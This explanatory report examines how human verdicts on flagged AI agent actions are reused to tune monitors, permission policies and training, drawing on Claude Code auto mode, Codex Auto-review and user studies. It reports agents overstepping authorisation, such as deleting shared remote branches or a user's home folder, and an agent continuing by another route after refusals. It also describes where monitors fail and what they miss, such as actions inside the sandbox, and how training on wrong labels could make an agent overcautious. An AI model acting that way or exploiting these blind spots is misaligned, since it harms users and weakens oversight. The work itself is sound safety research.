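# Human Triage of Flagged AI Agent Actions as Feedback for Monitors, Permissions and Training

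## Flags, triage decisions and where they are sent

An AI agent is a model that takes actions through tools, such as running commands, editing files and sending messages. Most of these actions are harmless, but a few are not, and there are far too many for anyone to read. Companies that deploy agents therefore use monitors. A monitor is a rule, a classifier or a second model that inspects the agent's actions and flags some of them as needing a decision. A triage decision is the ruling a person makes after looking at a flagged action. It settles that case, and developers can also use the record of it to correct the monitor, change what the agent may do without asking, or train the agent.

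Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about the company's coding agent, describes a case adapted from an internal incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a codebase; some exist only on the user's machine, others on a server that a whole team may share. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local ones. Anthropic calls this behaviour "overeager", meaning that the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised.

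Suppose a monitor flags the delete command. If the user decides that the remote branches should be deleted, the verdict is a dismissal, meaning that the flagged action is acceptable. If the user never wanted that, the verdict is a confirmation, meaning that the action is a violation. Permission prompts, in which the agent asks before running something, are flags too. Approving the action dismisses the flag, and denying it confirms the flag. The right verdict depends on what the user wanted, which the command alone does not reveal, so the same command can be routine in one session and a violation in another.

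### Approval before an action and review after it

A person can review a flagged action before or after it runs. Reviewing it beforehand can prevent harm. The reviewer is then usually the user, who knows what the request meant but is busy with something else. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts, and in the company's experiment most paid testers let a planted dangerous command through.

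Review after an action cannot stop a deletion, but the reviewer can see the whole sequence of actions and their results. The reviewer is often a security analyst who has to work out what the user wanted. OpenAI (2026) describes this kind of review for its internal use of Codex, its coding agent. When a security tool flags unusual Codex activity, an AI triage agent reads the Codex logs, which include the original request, the tool activity and any earlier approval decisions. It passes its analysis to the security team, which classifies the case as expected behaviour, a benign mistake, or activity that warrants escalation.

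The middle category makes the verdicts harder to reuse. The branch deletion would be a benign mistake, because nobody meant harm but the action still went beyond what the user had authorised. An organisation that files such cases under "no escalation needed" may end up recording them as dismissals, and every later use of the verdicts then relies on that label.

Few agent actions reach human triage. IT Brief Australia reported that over five months OpenAI's internal monitor covered tens of millions of coding trajectories (records of an agent's work on a task) and that about 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, which went to human teams. Many of those came from the company's own staged attacks. Checking actions before they ran was still only a future possibility. By October 2026 the process had more stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes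 on the model's internal activations, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by human response. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) built a similar filtering process for a simulated auditing agent, where fixed severity rules sent 10,210 findings to automated tracking and 243 to people. Their system was synthetic and had known defects, so the ratio may not carry over to other deployments.

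### Claude Code

In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most commands and edits. In auto mode, a classifier handles most of those approvals instead. Auto mode is the default for interactive terminal sessions, according to Anthropic's current documentation. The permission policy is the set of rules that decide which actions run automatically, which need approval and which the agent may never take. In auto mode, this policy has three tiers.

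- Tier 1 covers tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and text search, along with whatever the user's own rules allow. These run at once.
- Tier 2 covers writes and edits inside the project directory. These also run at once, because the user can review them later through version control.
- Tier 3 is everything else, including shell commands, web fetches, external tools and file operations outside the project. These go to the classifier.

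The classifier works in two stages. Stage 1 answers only yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. Stage 2 runs only if stage 1 flags the action, and it uses the same input but reasons step by step before answering. It clears most of the false alarms but also lets through a few additional dangerous actions. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose, which could wrongly sway the classifier's decision, and the tool outputs, which might contain hostile instructions.

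The branch deletion is a shell command, so it falls in tier 3, and the classifier should block it because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible. The agent then receives the denial with a reason and an instruction to find a safer approach rather than a way around the block. The classifier made this decision, so there is no triage decision to reuse unless a person reviews the block.

According to Anthropic's documentation, people can intervene at several points. A user can write "ask" rules that force a prompt for chosen commands, and the agent's first read outside its working directories also triggers a prompt. Blocked actions appear in a list, from which the user can approve one for a retry. After 3 blocks in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and ordinary prompts return until the user approves an action. An unattended run usually has nobody to prompt, so the agent carries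 on without taking the blocked action. The user can also lift many blocks by giving specific permission in the conversation. For example, "You can force-push" (overwrite a branch's history) has no effect unless the user names the branch, and even then it normally covers only that one action.

### Codex Auto-review

Codex runs in a sandbox, a restricted area in which the agent can read files, edit certain folders and run local commands. The agent has to request approval to do anything outside it, such as reaching a blocked network address. OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review* describes the auto-review feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because a second Codex agent answers the request in place of the user and the sandbox boundary stays the same.

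That reviewer gets more context than the Claude Code classifier. It sees the exact request and a compact transcript containing the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their outputs. It doesn't see the agent's hidden reasoning. It approves or denies the request and gives a rationale. After a denial, the agent must find a materially safer alternative or stop and ask the user.

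*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of the system's use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and were not reviewed. The other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to proceed after 4 of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other 3. Manual approval would have interrupted someone all 720 times, or 240 times as often. This is in line with the roughly 200-fold reduction that the company reports, though the ratios depend on the environment and the sandbox setup.

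Auto-review leaves few human decisions to learn from. Manual approval would have produced 720 human verdicts, many of them probably careless. Auto-review produces 3, all on actions that a model had already denied. The 713 approvals came from a model, so a developer who stored them as dismissals would be copying that model's mistakes. The 9,280 actions inside the sandbox got no verdict from a human or a model. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge this and note that a model hiding its intentions could act within the sandbox, which Auto-review does not check.

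A person still decides in a few other places. Users can open a list of up to 10 recent denials and approve one of the denied actions for a single retry. The approval covers only that exact action, and the retry goes back through the reviewer, which can deny it again if the policy does not let users override that kind of denial. When Codex operates desktop applications, the approval request for each application goes straight to the user. The system interrupts the agent's turn after 3 denials in a row or 10 within the last 50 reviews.

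### Three uses of a decision

A verdict can go to the monitor. Dismissals serve as labelled false alarms and confirmations as labelled hits, which the developer uses to retrain a classifier, rewrite a reviewer's instructions, move a threshold or build a test set. Anthropic did something similar when it collected 52 real overeager actions, from sessions where an employee had denied the action or it was flagged later, and tuned stage 1 of its classifier against them. A wrong dismissal makes the monitor less likely to flag that kind of action in every later session, while a wrong confirmation produces more false alarms, which take up reviewers' time. Either error is fairly easy to reverse, since the monitor keeps inspecting actions and the developer can correct the labels.

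A triage decision can also go to the permission policy. Codex users can approve an action once, or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. In Claude Code, Anthropic advises a user who disagrees with a denial to restate the intent and retry, add the destination to a trusted list, or write an allow rule so that the command runs without review from then on. A wrong dismissal does more harm here because matching actions stop raising flags, so nobody gets a second chance to notice the mistake. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on a handful of reports that the model GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. This happened most often when full access was on and neither the sandbox nor Auto-review was in place. The model tried to redirect the setting that points to the user's home folder, and deleted the folder by mistake. Those users may not have arrived at their settings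 through triage decisions, but the reports show how much damage a mistake can do without these checks. A wrong confirmation blocks the agent from harmless work, which also reduces safety because frustrated users switch to full access.

The remaining use is to train the agent, for instance by rewarding actions whose flags reviewers dismissed and penalising those whose flags they confirmed. A wrong dismissal then rewards a harmful action and makes the agent more likely to repeat it. Wrong confirmations can make the agent overcautious, so that it refuses legitimate work or asks about everything. Errors in training change what the agent tries to do, whereas errors in the monitor or the permission policy change what gets past the checks. Random errors partly cancel out over many training examples, but a systematic error on a recognisable kind of action gives the agent a consistent pattern to learn.

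### A running example

Three measures describe how well a monitor or a reviewer performs. Recall is the share of harmful actions that it catches. Precision is the share of flagged or confirmed actions that are harmful. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags or blocks. The last two are easy to confuse, but when harm is rare, a monitor or reviewer can have a low false-positive rate and still have low precision.

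In a hypothetical deployment, an agent performs 100,000 actions, 100 of them harmful. The monitor flags 1,000 actions, including 80 of the harmful ones, and gives each flag a score. Reviewers check flags after the actions have run and have time for only the 500 highest-scored, which include 60 harmful actions. They confirm 45 of those 60 as harmful, dismiss the other 15, and wrongly confirm 5 harmless actions.

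| What happened to the action | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never flagged | 20 | 98,980 | 99,000 |
| Flagged, not reviewed | 20 | 480 | 500 |
| Flagged, reviewed, dismissed | 15 | 435 | 450 |
| Flagged, reviewed, confirmed | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| All actions | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The monitor catches 80 of the 100 harmful actions, a recall of 80%. It also wrongly flags 920 of the 99,900 harmless actions, a false-positive rate of about 0.9%. Only 80 of its 1,000 flags are therefore correct, a precision of 8%. Precision is low despite the low false-positive rate because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so even a tiny fraction of them can account for most of the flags.

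The reviewers do better on precision, with 45 of their 50 confirmations correct (90%). They confirm 45 of the 60 harmful actions among the flags they open, a recall of 75%. Together, the monitor and reviewers catch 45 of the 100 harmful actions in the deployment.

The "harmful" column is available only because this example is invented. A real developer's log would hold 500 verdicts, made up of 50 confirmations and 450 dismissals, from which the developer would infer that 10% of the reviewed flags were violations. The true share is 12%. One in 30 dismissals is wrong, but the log doesn't show which ones. Of the 40 harmful actions that never got a verdict, 20 are among the 500 unopened flags and 20 are among the 99,000 actions that raised no flag.

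## How accurate dismissals and confirmations are

In the running example, careful reviewers catch 75% of the harmful actions they open, so only one dismissal in 30 is wrong. People who answer permission prompts in practice seem to catch far fewer. They also dismiss flags for several reasons, only some of which amount to judging that the action was safe.

### What a dismissal can mean

When a user approves an agent's command to delete old branches on a team's server, any of the following may be true.

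- The action is harmless. The branches are leftovers that nobody needs.
- The action is risky, but the user has the authority to order it and wants it done.
- The action goes too far, but the damage is minor. A colleague can restore the branches in a minute, so the user lets it pass.
- The user doesn't understand the command. The pattern that selects the branches is hard to read, and the user assumes it matches only old ones.
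- The user hasn't looked. This is the fortieth prompt of the afternoon, and the user clicks through it.

A dismissal generalises easily to other sessions only when the action was harmless. If the action was acceptable because the user had authorised it, the dismissal is a useful label when the developer keeps the user's instruction with it, and misleading otherwise. Approvals given without understanding the action or without looking at it don't reflect any judgement of it.

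Logs mostly lump these cases together. Anthropic's telemetry reference for Claude Code lists three fields for a permission prompt: whether the user accepted or rejected it, where the decision came from, and how long the agent waited for it. Anthropic's monitoring documentation for its Cowork agent lists the possible sources, including a configuration setting, a permanent user choice, a temporary one and a rejection. A developer can therefore tell a person's click from a stored rule, and a one-off approval from a standing one, but none of these fields records the person's reason.

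The time a user takes to approve a command is weak evidence of whether they read it. Nobody can read a long command in half a second, but a fast approval of a familiar command may be fully informed, and a two-minute wait may mean that the user was reading carefully or was away. Claude Code's traces also leave out the user's request and the details of the command by default, so a second reviewer may be unable to work out later what the user approved.

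Requiring analysts to give a reason when they close an alert can help distinguish authorised actions from bad alerts. Microsoft made a closing reason mandatory in Sentinel, its security-monitoring product, and the menu separates "Benign Positive, suspicious but expected" from a false positive caused by faulty alert logic. This does little about inattention, since an analyst who closes an alert without reading it can also choose a reason without thinking.

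Even attentive reviewers can misjudge an action when the prompt leaves out information they need. In 31 of the 290 incident reports that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses, the approval prompt showed a command without its effect on the user's files. For instance, a prompt to run a Python setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. The agent's own account of its actions may not help either. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), an experiment with 303 people, participants were widely susceptible to deception by a compromised agent.

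### The study of 1,053 testers

In a study published in August 2026, Anthropic measured how often people catch a dangerous permission prompt. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it ran nothing dangerous.

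The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%. Adding their refusals to the classifier's blocks would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%, so people like these would do little to correct its misses.

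Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

With this many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points either way. The setting raises larger doubts. The testers had no code of their own at risk, which probably made them less careful than usual, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The planted command was also blatant. People might even more often miss an action like the branch deletion, which is dangerous only because of what the user meant.

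Each tester saw only one planted command, so the study can't show whether a seventh of the testers were vigilant or whether every tester would catch about one in seven such commands. The difference matters to developers because vigilant reviewers' verdicts deserve more weight. The fall from 17% to 5% also compares different people, those who met the command early and those who met it late. Anthropic doesn't report whether it assigned the command's position at random, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. It also doesn't report how many harmless prompts the testers refused, so their accuracy on those prompts is unknown.

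Anthropic also sells the automated alternative, and it released these results in the post announcing auto mode as the default. Willison, a software developer who often writes about agent security, agreed that auto mode beats constant approval requests. He pointed out that 11% of the commands still got through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the separate prompt-injection results in the same post.

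Some evidence from real use is consistent with this. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had already flagged and had a model grade them for harm. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. However, users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, which could explain the direction of the difference as well as its size.

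### Approval rates are not accuracy rates

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March 2026. The approval rate alone doesn't show how accurate these decisions are. If one prompt in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all prompts, and users who approved 97% would be refusing too many.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans presented for their approval but only 3% of permission prompts, so they are evidently willing to refuse. A plan arrives at a natural pause and describes an outcome the user cares about, whereas a prompt interrupts the work to show a single command. Users often reject a plan just because they want the work done another way, so the 36-point gap is not an estimate of the harm they miss in prompts.

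*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measures how much better people judge an agent's requests when the prompt shows them more. In the study, 80 volunteers each reviewed 12 requests, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, and nothing in the request shows where the file's contents came from.

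With a conventional prompt, volunteers approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. This fell to 43.3% when the prompt included the exact details of the action, and to 32.5% when it also included the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps. Stating the combined consequence of these facts lowered it further to 24.2%, though with 20 people per interface this last improvement could be chance. Between the conventional prompt and the consequence interface, approval of legitimate requests also fell, from 91.7% to 85.8%, and the median decision time rose from 16 to 33 seconds. Much of the apparent carelessness with ordinary prompts may therefore be due to missing information. However, real users might not spend the extra 17 seconds when they see dozens of prompts a day.

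### Approving actions that nobody asked for

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested people on overeager actions, which are less obviously dangerous than Anthropic's planted commands. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, from sorting an inbox to getting to the airport. The tasks required 11 of these actions. The other 7 were overreach, such as buying $12 travel insurance or reading the user's private messages.

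Yan compared three permission designs. In the first, 34 participants approved or denied every action. In the second, a model let 8 actions run and escalated 10, including all 7 overreach actions, to the 44 participants. In the third, 35 participants wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, and received prompts only for the kinds they had set to "ask".

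| Permission design | Overreach approved when prompted | All overreach that ran |
|---|---|---|
| Participant decides every action | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 40.3% |
| Model escalates some actions | 142 of 308 (46.1%) | 46.1% |
| Participant writes rules first | 133 of 199 (66.8%) | 60.4% |

The 66.8% isn't directly comparable with the other approval rates. Participants who chose "never" for private data got no prompts about it, so only more permissive participants answered those prompts. The right-hand column avoids this problem, and rule-writers still have the worst result. After adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than participants who decided every action (95% interval 8 to 32 points). The difference between rule-writers and the escalation design was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Most of the rules (114 of 140) were set to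 "ask", so participants decided little in advance, and a person had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran.

Not all of these approvals were mistakes. Yan counted an action as overreach if the task didn't call for it, but a participant could look at the insurance and decide they wanted it. Among participants who decided every action, 88% approved the agent's phone call to the airport to confirm the flight, as did every rule-writer who saw the prompt. Many of them probably welcomed the call. Excluding that call, the three approval rates fall to 32%, 40% and 61%.

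Other approvals are harder to explain as changes of taste. Before the task, participants answered questions about similar actions. The rule-writers later saw 56 prompts about something they had personally said the assistant should never do, and they approved 24. The whole session took about 11 minutes on average. Neither Yan nor a developer reading the log could tell whether they had reconsidered or just clicked through. The day was also simulated, with no real money or messages at stake.

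### What practitioners report

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar change in reviewers' records.

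These are self-reports from volunteers, and the authors suspect that more of them grew careless than admitted it. The contrast with Anthropic's 13.6% is still striking, but the two results don't strictly conflict. They come from different people, and a person can read a command carefully without understanding what it will do. One interviewee approved an action and then watched the agent do something they hadn't expected.

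Attention also varies with the request. Most respondents (76.6%) said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. If they do, approval of a deletion should carry more weight than approval of a file read. But deadlines can reduce this attention. One interviewee described approving requests without much thought when rushing to deliver.

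Based on this, Salerno and colleagues warn developers of any system that learns from past decisions not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, or as evidence that the user wants the system to approve the next request for them. The approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or delivery pressure.

### How much a dismissal lowers the risk

Bayes' rule converts reviewers' error rates into the chance that a dismissed action is harmful. Write h for the share of flagged actions that are harmful, r for the reviewers' recall, and d for the share of harmless flags that they dismiss. Then:

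P(harmful, given a dismissal) = h(1 − r) / (h(1 − r) + (1 − h)d)

The numerator is the harmful actions that reviewers let through, and the denominator is everything they dismiss.

In the running example, the monitor raises 1,000 flags, of which 8% are harmful. If the reviewers were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, with a recall of 13.6%, they would confirm about 11 of the 80 harmful actions and dismiss 69. Anthropic gives no figure for harmless prompts, but if reviewers dismissed 97% of the 920 harmless flags, in line with the approval rate in real use, that would add 892 dismissals. Of the 961 dismissed flags, 69 would be harmful, or 7.2%, compared with 8% of all flags before review.

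The careful reviewers in the example do much better. Of the 500 flags they open, 12% are harmful, but only 3.3% of the flags they dismiss are. If the inattentive reviewers handled the same 500 flags, 10.8% of the flags they dismissed would be harmful.

The assumed 97% hardly affects the result for dismissals. At 93% the risk would be 7.5%, and at 99% it would be 7.1%. The share of harmful flags in the queue matters far more. In Yan's experiment, overreach made up 39% of the prompts when participants decided every action and 70% when they decided only the actions a model escalated, yet they approved it at similar rates. Yan's completion figures imply that about 21% of approvals were for overreach in the first case and about 55% in the second. So as a monitor gets better at picking out bad actions, a larger share of the dismissals its developer receives will be wrong, unless reviewers become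 correspondingly more suspicious.

The next table applies error rates from these studies to a queue in which 8% of flags are harmful. In Yan's study, "harmful" means overreach. Participants in Yan's study and in Hossain and colleagues' study saw a much higher share of bad actions than 8%, and people may be less watchful when bad actions are rare.

| Reviewers | Harmful actions they confirm | Harmless actions they dismiss | Dismissals that are harmful | Confirmations that are harmful |
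|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers, after 50 prompts | 5% | 97% (assumed) | 7.8% | 13% |
| Anthropic's testers, overall | 13.6% | 97% (assumed) | 7.2% | 28% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 45.0% | 91.7% | 5.0% | 32% |
| Yan, participant decides every action | 59.7% | 94.1% | 3.6% | 47% |
| Hossain and colleagues, combined consequence | 75.8% | 85.8% | 2.4% | 32% |
| Running example | 75.0% | 98.9% | 2.2% | 85% |

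Bayes' rule also quantifies the warning about repeated approvals. Each dismissal by an inattentive reviewer multiplies the odds of harm by (1 − r)/d, which is 0.89. If a user approved the same kind of action 20 times and a developer counted these as independent judgements, the developer's estimate of the odds would fall by a factor of about ten. But if the user was clicking from habit, the last 19 approvals add almost no evidence that the action is harmless.

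### When a confirmation carries more information

A confirmation multiplies the odds of harm by r/(1 − d), where r is the share of harmful actions that reviewers confirm and d is the share of harmless actions that they dismiss. For the inattentive reviewers this is about 4.5, which raises the risk from 8% to 28%, while a dismissal barely lowers it. Approving an action takes one click and lets the work continue, whereas refusing interrupts it, so reviewers who refuse have usually noticed something.

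Even so, 72% of those confirmations would be wrong, and that result depends heavily on the assumption that reviewers dismiss 97% of harmless flags. If they dismissed 99%, 46% of their confirmations would be wrong, and if they dismissed 93%, 86% would be. A developer who wants to train on confirmations needs to know how often reviewers refuse harmless actions, a figure missing from Anthropic's study.

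Confirmations lose their value when reviewers refuse harmful actions hardly more often than harmless ones. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts came close to this, catching 5% of harmful actions and refusing an assumed 3% of harmless ones. Confirmations are also less reliable when harmful actions are rare, and these may make up far less than 8% of permission prompts that no monitor has filtered. If one in 1,000 were harmful, only about one in 220 of the inattentive reviewers' refusals would concern a harmful action.

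When reviewers are very cautious, a dismissal can be stronger evidence than a confirmation, which reverses the usual pattern. If reviewers catch 99% of harmful actions and wrongly confirm 5% of harmless ones, a confirmation multiplies the odds of harm by about 20, while a dismissal divides them by 95. The results of Hossain and colleagues lean slightly in this direction. Showing people the combined consequence halved the risk that a dismissed action was harmful but made confirmations no more reliable, because people refused more harmless actions as well as more harmful ones.

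People also stop agents for reasons unrelated to harm. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a model to classify 500,000 human interruptions of Claude Code. In 32% of them, people were supplying missing technical context or corrections, in 17% the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and in 5% people had changed their requirements. Interrupting an agent is different from denying a permission prompt, but a user can deny a prompt for any of the same reasons, and the log would record a rejection each time.

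Even when a user denies an action because they object to it, it can be unclear how much they object to. A user who refuses to let the agent read a password file may object to reading that one file, or to any approach that needs the password. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed had refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals.

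## Which flags are reviewed and what the labels leave out

An action is labelled only if a monitor flags it and a reviewer opens the flag. Both steps favour actions that look suspicious, so the labelled actions are not a representative sample of what the agent did. This selection bias remains even with better reviewers or more labels collected the same way.

In the running example, a developer who collects the confirmations gets only 45 of the 100 harmful actions. Reviewers dismissed another 15, and the log has no verdict on the remaining 40.

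The missing cases probably differ in kind from the confirmed ones. For example, a monitor that flags the usual command for deleting a remote branch may not flag a cleanup script that deletes the same branches, because the script looks routine. If it doesn't, nobody reviews the agent's action, and the developer never learns that the monitor misses deletions of this kind.

### Why recall from the log is meaningless

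A developer can't measure the monitor's recall from the log, because the log contains only actions the monitor flagged. The monitor flagged all 45 confirmed violations in the log, so recall calculated from it is 100%, but the true figure is 80%. Even a monitor that missed 99 of the 100 harmful actions would have a calculated recall of 100%. The calculated false-positive rate is also 100%, since the monitor flagged every action that reviewers dismissed.

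Precision is less distorted because it concerns only flagged actions, but the reviewed flags still overstate it. Even if the reviewers made no mistakes, the flags they opened would show a precision of 12%, while the precision across all 1,000 flags is 8%, because only 4% of the actions behind the 500 unopened flags are harmful. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, an article on medical testing, explains that precision stays unbiased if the test result alone determines which cases people check. Here the reviewers also used the monitor's score to choose which flags to open.

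The log is also misleading to a developer choosing between monitors. Suppose a new monitor would catch 90 of the 100 harmful actions: 40 of the 45 that reviewers confirmed, 13 of the 15 they wrongly dismissed, 18 of the 20 in unopened flags, and 19 of the 20 that the current monitor missed. Tested on the log, it catches 40 of 45 violations, or 89%, and looks worse than the current monitor, which flagged all 45. Its 13 catches among the wrongly dismissed actions count as false alarms.

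### Selective labels

Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines which cases ever get a label. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) formalised it for machine learning. The standard example is bail, where a judge decides whether a defendant awaits trial at home or in jail. Researchers can observe new crimes only by the defendants whom judges released, so nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released.

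This matters when someone proposes to replace the judge with an algorithm, because the algorithm may release people whom the judge jailed. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) dealt with the missing outcomes partly by using the near-random assignment of cases to judges. In its simulation, an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.8% without jailing more people.

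Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, called contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. It starts with the people whom the most lenient judge released, since their outcomes are known. The algorithm then picks the riskiest of them to jail until its release rate matches a stricter judge's, and the researchers compare crime rates among the people each left free. The comparison is fair only if the judges saw similar cases.

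An organisation could adapt contraction to unopened flags. If it distributes flags among reviewers at random and some reviewers open many more than others, the verdicts of the most thorough reviewer show what the others are skipping. But contraction can't help with unflagged actions, because no reviewer sees them. In agent monitoring, labels are also missing for the actions that look safest, all of which went ahead, whereas in bail they are missing for the people judges consider most dangerous, who are in jail.

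*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two conditions under which selective labels still allow a precise estimate. The first is that labels are missing at random given the recorded information, meaning the decision-maker didn't act on anything outside the record. The second is overlap, meaning every kind of case has some chance of getting a label. If the decision-maker used unrecorded information, the data may only narrow the answer to a range.

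A queue that reviewers open strictly in order of score meets the missing-at-random condition, because the score is recorded. It fails the overlap condition, because flags below the cut-off have no chance of review. Letting reviewers pick flags by instinct may give more kinds of flag a chance of review, but the choice can depend on things the log doesn't contain, such as a colleague's complaint about missing files.

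### Verification bias in medical testing

Medical researchers had already met this problem. Doctors usually send patients for a biopsy only after an abnormal screening test, so researchers rarely find out whether patients with normal results were ill. This is called "verification bias". *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on predicting acute coronary syndrome, treats it as closely related to selective labels and cites Begg and Greenes's 1983 work on it.

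Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example in which 100 of 500 screened patients have abnormal scans. Doctors biopsy 75 of those 100 and find disease in 50. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find disease in 5. Among the biopsied patients, the scan catches 50 of 55 cases, a recall of 91%.

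Begg and Greenes's correction applies the disease rate in each biopsied group to everyone with the same scan result. Two-thirds of the biopsied patients with abnormal scans were ill, which implies about 67 cases among all 100 patients with abnormal scans. One in 8 of the biopsied patients with normal scans was ill, which implies 50 cases among all 400 with normal scans. The scan therefore caught about 67 of 117 cases, a recall of 57%.

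The correction works only because doctors biopsied some patients with normal scans. In the running example, reviewers opened no unflagged actions, so there is no rate to apply to the other 99,000.

Researchers have often overlooked this bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review by Greenes and Begg that found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980. A later review found the bias in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals.

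### Learning when only flags bring feedback

A further difficulty is that a monitor that keeps learning from its own flags gets labels only for the actions it flags. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992), in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, studied a learner with the same limitation. It accepts or rejects each item in a series but finds out the right answer only for the items it accepts, like someone sorting apples who can check an apple only by tasting it.

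When reviewers see only flagged actions, they can correct a monitor's false alarms but not its misses. This is especially bad for a monitor that adjusts only after a mistake, because every correction pushes it towards flagging less. *Practical learning from one-sided feedback* (2007) reports that such feedback can severely impair the perceptron, a simple classifier that learns this way. One of the paper's examples is a spam filter whose users never look in the spam folder.

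To avoid this, the learner has to taste some apples that it expects to reject. In monitoring terms, it has to flag some actions that look harmless, purely to find out whether they are. Nearly all the earlier algorithms chose these at random. Chase and Mehalel (2024), in *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, gave the first widely applicable learner that needs no randomness, and proved that it makes at most on the order of

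√(L × T × log T)

mistakes. T is the number of items, and L, the Littlestone dimension, measures how complicated the set of possible rules is. With full feedback, the best learner makes at most L mistakes however long the series runs. For L = 10 and 100,000 actions, that is 10 mistakes, compared with a bound of roughly 3,400 for apple tasting if the unstated constant factor is 1. These are worst-case limits, and some of the mistakes would be unnecessary flags raised to obtain a label. They still suggest how much harder it is to learn without hearing about misses.

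The bound assumes that one of the possible rules is always right. *Apple Tasting* (2024) covers the more realistic case where no rule is. Both assume the feedback is correct, but the careful reviewers in the running example miss a quarter of the harmful actions they open.

### How retraining reinforces the gaps

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, showed mathematically how a small difference can grow when a system retrains on what people find where it sends them. Their model has one police officer, two neighbourhoods, and an urn of balls, with one colour for each neighbourhood. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching neighbourhood. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

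Suppose a patrol discovers a crime 10% of the time in neighbourhood A and 11% of the time in B. In the model, the share of patrols going to B is certain to approach 100%, although a sensible allocation would be close to even. If the crime rates are equal, the long-run split depends on chance, weighted by the number of balls of each colour at the start, and the officer never learns that the neighbourhoods are the same.

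The researchers then simulated two areas of Oakland, starting the urn with 609 and 379 balls to match past incident records. Based on estimated drug use, the busier area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but it ended up with all of them. Adding crimes residents had reported reduced the error but did not eliminate it, even though the simulation assumed that residents reported crimes at the true rate.

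The same thing could happen with different kinds of agent action. If reviewers confirm slightly more violations among file deletions than among uploads, a retrained monitor may score deletions higher. Reviewers then open more deletions, find more violations there, and add more examples of bad deletions to the monitor's training data. User complaints are the equivalent of residents' reports, and they help only with harm that somebody notices.

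The analogy is inexact. The urn contains only counts, whereas a monitor reads the action and may learn something from deletions that also applies to uploads. But the officer still visits the neglected neighbourhood occasionally, while reviewers who see only actions above a fixed score may never see the neglected kind.

Card fraud is closer to agent triage because investigators check alerts one at a time. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, used more than 75 million online transactions, about 0.2% of them fraudulent. They assumed investigators could check 100 cards a day and trained classifiers on different sets of labels. One set contained only the investigators' recent verdicts, and another contained older transactions, where cardholders had had time to dispute fraudulent charges.

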